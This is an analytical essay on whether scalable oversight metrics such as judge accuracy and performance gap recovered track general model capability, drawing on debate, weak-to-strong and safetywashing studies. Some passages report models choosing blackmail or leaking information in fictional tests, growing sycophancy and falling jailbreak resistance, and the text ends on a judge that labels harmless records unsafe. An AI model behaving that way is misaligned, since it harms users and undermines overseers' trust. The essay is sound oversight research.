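# Do Scalable Oversight Metrics Measure Oversight or General Model Capability?

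## What do scalable oversight experiments measure?

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker judge or teacher supervise a more capable AI model. The need for them comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train today's assistants. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so the rating would carry little information about either.

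Researchers have proposed several remedies. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In consultancy, the judge hears a single model argue for a single answer. In another approach, researchers train a strong model on a weak model's labels and measure how much the strong model outperforms the weak one. This is still mostly laboratory work, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented use of a scalable oversight protocol in production at a frontier AI lab. The case for these methods therefore rests heavily on experiments, most of which report their results as one of two numbers.

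### Testing oversight with known answers

Oversight is hard to test because someone has to know the right answer to check whether a judge reached it, and scalable oversight is meant for situations in which no human does. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested a workaround called "sandwiching". The researcher picks a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to match the result by some process of their own.

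Cotra set a condition for such projects: "If you're making the model larger, it doesn't count." The goal was to draw out ability that a model already has, which researchers call elicitation. A larger model is more capable whether or not anyone has learned to supervise it better.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental programme. In the full version, experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they grade what the non-experts achieved, because the experiment is meant to resemble a future in which there are no experts to ask. In practice, Bowman and colleagues simplified this by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions whose answers were already known. This makes grading easy and exact, but it limits the experiment to questions that have one unambiguous answer and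 are of a kind common enough on the web that the model has probably had some training on them.

Bowman and colleagues paired people with a chat assistant on samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a set of high school to professional exam questions. Unaided participants averaged 57.2%, and the model alone scored 65.6% at best. Participants working with the model reached 75.4%, against an estimated 90% for experts. Since this beat both the people and the model alone, the people were evidently contributing something. They learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic, and to restart the conversation when they suspected it was justifying an earlier mistake. The researchers excluded one participant who scored 84% unaided, because someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a weak supervisor.

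Human participants are slow and expensive, so many later experiments use a weaker model instead. This adds another layer of analogy, because the weaker model stands in for a person but may not make the mistakes a person would make when overseeing a superhuman model.

### Judge accuracy and performance gap recovered

In one standard design, a judge gets help from an agent, the stronger model under oversight, and a protocol sets the rules for how they interact. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the agent and several models, most of them weaker, as judges. They reduced the questions in nine existing sets to two options each and compared the debate and consultancy protocols with a baseline in which the judge answers alone.

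The judge can be weaker because it is less capable or only because it has less information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studies the second case. The agents could read a science-fiction story and the judges could not, so the judges had to rely on the agents' arguments and on quotations that a tool had checked against the text. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help, which is about chance with two options, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same three conditions.

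These percentages are judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. In consultancy, the lone agent might argue for either the correct or the wrong answer, so Khan and colleagues run each question both ways and average the results. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 questions when the consultant defends the correct answer, and on 50 of 100 when it defends the wrong one, judge accuracy is 70%.

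The other standard design, from Burns and colleagues, is weak-to-strong training, and it has no judge. It goes in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label fresh examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model could do on the task.

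The metric is performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which keeps the same three steps, gives it as

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the strong ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, it usually recovered closer to a tenth.

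It is a little surprising that a student model can outperform its teacher when it is trained to copy the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the large model already represents the task well, and even flawed labels are enough to elicit that ability. They caution that the ability may be unusually easy to elicit because large models have read a great deal of text by people who perform these tasks well, whereas nobody will have written comparable text about superhuman performance.

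### General capability

Both numbers depend on models doing well at some task, and models that do well at one task tend to do well at others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how different benchmarks, the standard test sets for models, rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and around 0 means that one order is no guide to the other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for two in different categories.

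Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because almost any two tests will rank newer models above older ones if the models range from 2019 to 2025, and some pairs of tests had only a handful of models in common. Still, the scores are correlated enough for one number to summarise a good part of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single common factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half, in a dataset with more gaps that included video, computer use and game-playing. The size of the general factor presumably depends a good deal on which tests are included.

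The best-known attempt at such a number is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope governs how fast the score climbs from there. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the fit places benchmarks as well as models on one scale, it can compare two models that never took the same test. On the published index Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the units mean nothing beyond that. The best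 score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate the frontier covers the distance between those two models in under a year and a half, which is not a long time between two papers on the same oversight method.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures what a model can do. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one involving images. No one knows why the general factor exists. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either way, a newer model will probably do better on most of what a researcher measures, possibly including oversight.

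### The suspicion, and three claims inside it

Let M(P, A, J) be the score that a protocol P gets with agent A and judge J on a fixed set of questions. Suppose one team reports a judge accuracy of 70% for debate, and two years later another team reports 80% for a revised form of debate, with newer models as both agent and judge. The ten-point gain might come from the revision or from the models. If better models raise M even when P stays the same, readers cannot tell from the two scores whether the revision improved the protocol. The same argument applies to PGR, with a training method in place of the protocol and a student and teacher in place of the agent and judge.

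*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case with no oversight, in which a hypothetical judge believes whatever the agent chooses to assert. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would score above 90%.

Kenton and colleagues call it a "key objective" of scalable oversight that judge accuracy should increase as AI capabilities do. They are right to want this, because an effective protocol converts the agent's extra ability into better judgements. But accuracy can rise in the same way even when the protocol contributes nothing.

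There are really three claims here, and they are easy to run together:

- **The dataset tracks capability.** More capable models answer its questions better, with no oversight involved.
- **The metric tracks capability.** With the protocol or training method fixed, judge accuracy or PGR rises as the models improve.
- **The method's gain tracks capability.** The advantage of one method over another, with the same models and questions on both sides of the comparison, grows as the models improve.

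The claim about datasets is nearly true by construction for much of this literature. Kenton and colleagues take some of their questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether safety benchmarks merely track general capability, uses the same two datasets in its capability score.

But even when scores on a dataset track capability, an oversight metric computed on it may not, because the metric also depends on the protocol. Khan and colleagues used the same reading questions and judge model for debate and consultancy, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The trend in PGR also varies by task. When Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels with no further refinement, PGR rose with student size on language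 tasks but fell on chess puzzles. So whether a metric tracks capability has to be checked for each method and task.

The protocol gain is the change in a judge's score when only the protocol changes. Suppose that three successive generations of judge score 50%, 60% and 70% unaided, and 60%, 70% and 80% with debate. Both sets of scores rise with capability, but the protocol gain stays at ten points. Some recent work studies this gain directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's answers better with debate than with consultancy or with the answer alone.

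But a gain can also depend on the models. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's. For small students, this did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels. For the largest student with the smallest teacher, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Better models cannot explain that improvement, because the models were the same with and without the added term, but its size depends on the pairing of student and teacher as much as on the method.

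## How does the capability-correlation test work, and how did oversight datasets fare?

In 2024, Ren and colleagues directly tested one of these claims, that more capable models score higher on the datasets with or without oversight. They applied the test to dozens of safety benchmarks to look for safetywashing, in which a developer trains a bigger model, sees its "safety" score rise along with its other scores, and presents the rise as progress in safety. They concluded that around half of the benchmarks were vulnerable to safetywashing, including both datasets they chose to represent scalable oversight.

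### From a table of scores to a single correlation

The method begins with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each of twelve ordinary capability benchmarks, among them MMLU, GSM8K, a set of medical exam questions and several tests of commonsense reasoning. Ren and colleagues filled in one table for 26 chat models and another for 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The calculation then has five steps:

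1. Standardise each column: subtract its mean from every score and divide by its standard deviation. Without this, a benchmark whose scores run from 10% to 90% would swamp one whose scores run from 70% to 80%.
2. Find the first principal component of the table. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Of all such lists, it is the one whose weighted sums spread the models furthest apart.
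3. Use these weights to give each model a capability score.
4. Run the same models on the safety benchmark, reversing its scale if necessary so that a higher score means a safer model.
5. Rank the models by capability score and again by safety score, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is the benchmark's capability correlation.

If *B_ij* is the standardised score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w_j* is the weight of that benchmark, step 3 is

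capability score(*i*) = Σ_*j* *w_j* *B_ij*

A model that is average on every benchmark scores 0. An ordinary average would weight the benchmarks equally. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that accompanied the paper, adamk explains that the principal component instead gives more weight to the benchmarks that better separate the models. He suspects that plain averages would have produced very similar results.

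The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for only about a twelfth, given enough models. Release dates may explain part of the share. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found, on a later set of models, that adjusting for release date lowered the leading factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

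Ren and colleagues also repeated step 5 with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of the capability score. Where developers had not published this number, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, the estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens is 8.4 × 10²² operations. Ren and colleagues had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This second correlation is a useful check because compute does not depend on anyone's choice of benchmarks, but it is not a very independent one, since compute and the capability score correlate at 96.5% among base models.

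(Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 96.5% is a coefficient of 0.965.)

The paper gives two reference points for judging whether a correlation is high. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests with similar purposes, correlate at 81.5%. Among chat models, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation near that level is about as closely related to general capability as capability benchmarks are to each other. The paper classes correlations below 40% as low but gives no reason for that cutoff.

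### A worked example with five models

The capability scores below are real scores of five chat models. The safety scores are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 4.85 | 1 | 61% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 2 | 68% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
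| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 4 | 35% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 5 | 38% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With *n* models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

The two rankings agree except that the top two models are swapped, and so are the bottom two. These two swaps lower the correlation from 1 to 0.8, which is slightly above the figure for one of the real oversight datasets.

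Now suppose the developer of the smallest model trains it specifically for this benchmark, and it scores 70%. It moves from fourth place to first and pushes three other models down a place. The squared differences add up to 22, and the correlation falls to −0.1. With 26 models, one such model has much less influence, but the correlation still depends on which models are included as well as on the benchmark.

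Spearman's formula uses only the order of the models. Swapping the top two models in the table, which are 0.27 apart in capability, lowers the correlation as much as swapping the bottom two, which are 5.70 apart. Likewise, a safety benchmark could have a correlation of 0.8 even if all its scores lay between 50% and 52%. Better models would hardly improve the score on such a benchmark, and a method aimed at the safety problem could easily stand out. adamk and colleagues do not address this in the post, but adamk grants in the discussion that such a benchmark would usually be less open to safetywashing.

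### The result for GPQA and QuALITY

Ren and colleagues tested two datasets for scalable oversight, GPQA and QuALITY. GPQA contains graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Its creators hoped this difficulty would make realistic oversight experiments possible, because a non-expert could not simply check the answer. QuALITY asks questions about long passages that a reader has to understand as a whole. Bowman and colleagues used it, with a limit on reading time, alongside the MMLU questions in their experiment with human participants.

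Among chat models, GPQA had a capability correlation of 77.7% and a compute correlation of 77.2%. For QuALITY, the figures were 88.8% and 91.6%. Capability correlations were similar among base models, at 80.4% for GPQA and 90.5% for QuALITY.

These correlations are high enough for both GPQA and QuALITY to count as capability benchmarks. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks is 67.5%, but a capability correlation compares a test with a composite of twelve benchmarks, which is less noisy than a single test. A fairer comparison is how well the twelve benchmarks correlate with that composite, which is about 83% on average among chat models. This figure is somewhat inflated because each benchmark is part of the composite. GPQA falls slightly below it, while QuALITY exceeds it and correlates with the composite more strongly than ten of the twelve benchmarks do.

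In the version of the paper that Ren and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, they treat GPQA as exactly that. There it is one of the inputs to the capability score, for a slightly different panel of 22 chat and 24 base models. (That version also extracts the component from rank correlations, so that outliers such as the tiny Qwen model matter less.)

The panel is from 2024 and is now old. It consists of open-weight models such as Llama-2, Llama-3, Falcon and Qwen-1.5. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and when they scored GPT-4o separately, it scored clearly higher than the rest. Newer models have not changed the result for GPQA, at least. When Epoch AI ran its own principal component analysis on a later collection that included GPT-5, GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, had the largest weight in the general component.

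Ren and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their two correlations. They argue that many scalable oversight methods are "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement" whose real aim is better performance on mathematics and question answering. As evidence, they point out that some researchers have come to use "scalable oversight" for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning to make it better at mathematics. That may well be a fair complaint about how people use the term, but the correlations don't show whether debate or weak-to-strong training is repackaged capability work.

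### Safety benchmarks that do not follow capability

If every safety benchmark had come out near 80%, the test would be uninformative, because it might only show that better models do better at whatever anyone measures. The results in fact cover nearly the whole range:

| Benchmark (chat models) | A high score means that the model | Capability correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
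| QuALITY | understands long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| GCG | resists attacks that append computer-generated text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts that people wrote to get round its rules | −31.4% | −15.2% |
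| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

TruthfulQA is the dataset most similar to the oversight datasets. Researchers often use it to study truthfulness and deception, but Ren and colleagues conclude that for chat models it mostly measures accuracy. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse with capability, with the more capable chat models in the panel more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Resistance to jailbreaks also got somewhat worse with capability, though this depended heavily on the type of model. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models, so training can change how a safety property relates to capability.

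Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that benchmarks of what a model knows tend to correlate with general capability, while benchmarks of how it tends to behave often do not. GPQA and QuALITY belong with the knowledge tests. Making such a test harder does not necessarily weaken the correlation. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to mislead models to an older set of language tasks, and its capability correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original tasks.

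But a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. BBQ, which measures social bias, has one part where the text gives too little information to answer the question and another where it gives enough. The capability correlation was −37.3% for the first part and 76.8% for the second. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks, similarly found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

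### Taking accuracy out of a calibration score

Two results on calibration show that changing the metric while keeping the same dataset can remove most of the correlation. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct.

A common measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it takes the model's confidence in each answer, subtracts 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, squares the result and averages over all questions. Lower is better. If *c* is a level of confidence and *p*(*c*) is the share of correct answers among those given with that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

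Brier score = E[(*p*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))]

where E is the average over the model's answers. The first part is the calibration error. The second, the refinement term, contains no comparison between confidence and results. It shrinks as *p*(*c*) approaches 1, which is to say as the model gets nearly everything right. RMS (root mean square) calibration error is the square root of the first part alone.

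For example, a weak model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of its Brier score is 0 and the other part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model is 70% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time. Its confidence is off by 20 points, so its calibration part is 0.2² = 0.04, but the other part is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The stronger model gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.13 against 0.24, despite much worse calibration. RMS calibration error ranks their calibration correctly, at 0 for the weak model and 0.20 for the strong one.

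Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They reversed both scales so that higher meant better calibrated. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

The separation is less clean than those headline figures suggest. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, RMS calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with chat models' accuracy, which is above the paper's threshold for a low correlation. Rescaling each model's confidence with a standard one-number adjustment reduced the correlation to −7.0%. Even when a metric's formula leaves out accuracy, more accurate models may be better calibrated, so the relationship has to be measured.

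Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score works well for comparing two calibration techniques on one model but misleads when people use it to compare different models. Judge accuracy has much the same limitation. Ren and colleagues would rather have metrics with the control for capability built in, as it is in RMS calibration error, than a rule that researchers always hold the models fixed. They think such rules are too weak. In early work on whether image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures, researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them.

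They therefore also recommend that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its capability correlation and aim for a low one, and that developers not claim a safety advance based on a highly correlated score. They advise researchers to focus on problems that larger models alone will not solve.

If better models will solve a safety problem by themselves, a high correlation with capability is good news about the problem, even though it is bad for the benchmark. adamk and colleagues say the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. An oversight protocol under which judges became more accurate as agents became more capable would succeed by that standard, but its judge accuracy would fail the correlation test.

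### What the test left out

Every figure for GPQA and QuALITY comes from models answering the questions on their own, with no judge, weak teacher or protocol. Ren and colleagues therefore measured how well a single model does on the questions that scalable oversight experiments use, not M(P, A, J), the score that a protocol P gets with a given agent A and judge J.

An oversight experiment needs questions that more capable models tend to answer better. Sandwiching requires an agent that knows more than its judge, and PGR divides by the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong ceiling. On a dataset with a capability correlation of zero, a more capable model would tend to know no more than a less capable one, so a judge would gain nothing from listening to it and the denominator of PGR would be close to zero. Correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% are therefore roughly what an experimenter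 should want from the dataset, and it seems odd to count them against the experiment.

Khan and colleagues took their stories from QuALITY, the dataset of the two that correlates more strongly with capability, and their model judge did 22 points better with debate than with consultancy. That correlation doesn't explain the gap, because the dataset is the same in both conditions. It could help explain why a later team with better agents reports higher judge accuracy. This is a real problem, but a narrower one than the claim that oversight methods are just capability work.

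Testing the metrics themselves would require fixing a protocol and a set of questions, running many pairs of agent and judge, and correlating judge accuracy with the capability scores of both. Repeating the runs with a second protocol would give a correlation for the protocol gain, and a similar exercise with students and teachers would give one for PGR. A panel of 26 models contains 325 pairs of a stronger and a weaker model, so this would take far more runs than giving each model one exam. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Desai and colleagues, who used the broadest recent panel, excluded all multi-turn tasks, which rules out debate.

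Several studies have run similar tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges, though without an oversight protocol. The models read records of an AI agent's actions and decided whether its behaviour was unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records classified correctly) had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. Specificity, the share of harmless records classified as harmless, had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.07. Specificity therefore looks independent of capability, but a model can score perfectly on it by classifying every record as harmless. Its low correlation with MMLU is also unstable, since the correlation was 0.85 in the first nine models tested.

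*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured both how accurately models check solutions to problems and how much that checking helps. It defined the second measure, verifier gain, as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Across 21 models, those that solved more problems were generally more accurate checkers, but they did not gain more from checking their own work. A metric can evidently rise with ability while the corresponding gain stays flat, although the paper measured ability by accuracy on the same nine datasets, not by a separate capability score.

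Other work relates oversight results to properties other than general capability. Kenton and colleagues rated debaters by how often they persuaded the judge, and found that judges were only marginally more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more from a weak teacher's labels on tasks where the two models' predictions differed more. The paper also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that holds for both teachers and students, the gains from weak labels might shrink as both improve, whereas the suspicion that oversight metrics measure general capability would predict the opposite.

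The closest approach so far uses games. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the researchers played many language models against one another in four oversight games and fitted curves of how performance changes with capability. In one game, a model argues for a false claim and another tries to show a judge that the claim is false. The second model wins when the judge reaches the right verdict, so its win rate is close to judge accuracy under debate.

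## When can a correlation with capability mislead?

Suppose an experiment with many pairs of agents and judges found a correlation of 0.8 between judge accuracy under debate and general capability. This would not establish that judge accuracy mostly measures capability, because two things can rise together over the years for separate reasons, and a different set of models or capability benchmarks might have given 0.5. Low correlations are no easier to interpret, because a noisy metric, or one on which every model scores near the top, will correlate weakly with almost anything.

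### Release dates

Newer models tend to be more capable than older ones and have usually had more safety training. A benchmark that responded only to safety training could therefore correlate with capability across models released over a few years. Ren and colleagues allow for such changes in training when they advise developers to recheck the correlations as new techniques come into use.

The standard way to take out the effect of a third variable is a partial correlation. Write *r_mc* for the correlation between the metric and capability, *r_md* for the metric and release date, and *r_cd* for capability and release date. With release date held fixed, the correlation between the metric and capability is

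*r_mc·d* = (*r_mc* − *r_md* *r_cd*) / √((1 − *r_md*²)(1 − *r_cd*²))

Suppose the metric and capability correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with release date. Then

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

Among models of about the same age, then, the more capable ones would score only slightly better. But this result is very sensitive to how strongly capability and score each correlate with release date. If both of those correlations were 0.80, the correlation between capability and score after controlling for release date would be 0.44, and if both were 0.90, it would be −0.05. Few panels contain enough models to tell these cases apart.

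Adjusting for release date also removes some real differences in capability, because the date stands in for whatever developers changed in the meantime, including larger training runs and better data as well as safety training. The correlation can therefore fall even if date is related to the metric only through capability. In that case, the metric's correlation with date would be 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and adjusting for date would lower its correlation with capability from 0.80 to about 0.57. Only a larger fall, such as the one to 0.28, suggests that something else has been improving the metric over time.

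In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu adjusted scores from a public leaderboard, as it stood in July 2026, for model release date. After exclusions, the data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, where one model can appear several times under different reasoning settings. The main tests use the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The leading factor's share of the common variance would collapse if the factor were purely a trend over time, and would stay the same if it had nothing to do with time. It fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so most of the general factor remained after the adjustment.

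The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Keeping one row per model gives a larger fall (24.1 points), but from a higher starting share (90.2%).

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a related adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard and concluded that the leaderboard's dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. Adjusting for size is awkward when the question is about capability, because making a model larger is one of the main ways to make it more capable.

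### Two tests that disagreed

Zhu mainly asked whether four of the twelve benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and the use of software tools, measure anything beyond general capability. Oversight metrics raise a similar question. Two reasonable tests of the benchmarks gave opposite answers.

One test looks for a factor that the four benchmarks share with each other but not with the rest. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, Zhu counted a factor only if it explained more variance than the corresponding factor usually does in random data. The second factor in the original scores was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed after the date adjustment too, so Zhu found no factor specific to the four benchmarks.

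The other test hides one of the four benchmarks and predicts its scores from the remaining eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a statistically clear improvement. By this test, the leaderboard does contain information that a single capability score doesn't capture.

The two results are compatible because, with 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to stand out from noise, while the prediction test can detect a small improvement. The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. It was also at least as large for the eight benchmarks unrelated to professional work, so it is not evidence that the four measure something special.

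An oversight metric could correlate very highly with capability and still partly measure something else. A correlation of 0.8 between two sets of scores leaves 36% of the variance in one unexplained by the other. Some of that unexplained variance is noise and some may be skill at oversight, and the correlation alone can't separate them.

### Small panels

The correlations in Ren and colleagues' paper are calculated from 26 chat models. If those models were independent of one another, the usual approximation would put a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.90 around GPQA's correlation of 0.78. That interval is wide, but every value in it is a substantial correlation. The paper's cutoff for a low correlation, 0.40, is less reliable, because with 26 models a measured correlation at that level is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

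Wang and colleagues compared several benchmarks of agent safety using fewer models. The benchmarks included R-Judge, the source of their results on models as judges, and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out. Among the first seven models, specificity on R-Judge (recognising harmless records as harmless) had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off in which cautious models refuse harmful tasks but also judge harmless records to be harmful.

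Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The near-zero figure is also unstable, because leaving out one developer's models could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

The link between capability and misalignment similarly weakened when more models were added. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and scored how often they avoided doing so. They measured capability as the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA. Among the original 21 models, the more capable ones tended to avoid these actions less often, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.16 among all 40 models and +0.07 among the 19 added models.

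The data can't establish whether the correlation no longer holds for newer models. The 95% interval for the change in correlation from 21 to 40 models runs from −0.25 to +0.78, and the interval for the original correlation of −0.44 already included zero. Wang and colleagues planned each extension after seeing the earlier results, and they treat all of these analyses as exploratory. They calculate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62.

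### Related models

The developer can matter as much as the date. Wang and colleagues had at least four models from each of six developers, and calculated the correlation between capability and safety within each group:

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
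| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

These groups are so small that chance matters. Two unrelated rankings of four models are exact opposites one time in 24, so Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. But developers also differ when their models are similarly capable. At about the same capability score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. A correlation across the whole panel therefore depends partly on which developers are in it and how many models each contributes.

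Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Desai and colleagues therefore resample whole model families when they calculate uncertainty. Their 53 models belong to 31 families.

A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much information related models can lose. If *n* sources have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth about

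*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to the errors of nine language models acting as judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, got 2.6 from 21 judge configurations. Errors there correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so even judges from different developers shared many mistakes. These numbers concern mistakes on the same questions and don't carry over directly to a correlation across models. They do bear on any oversight experiment that repeats a result with several model judges and counts each as a separate confirmation.

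### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

Of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, R-Judge comes closest to oversight, because the model has to judge what an agent did. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU scores, while specificity hardly did, so by the correlation test alone, specificity would be the better safety metric.

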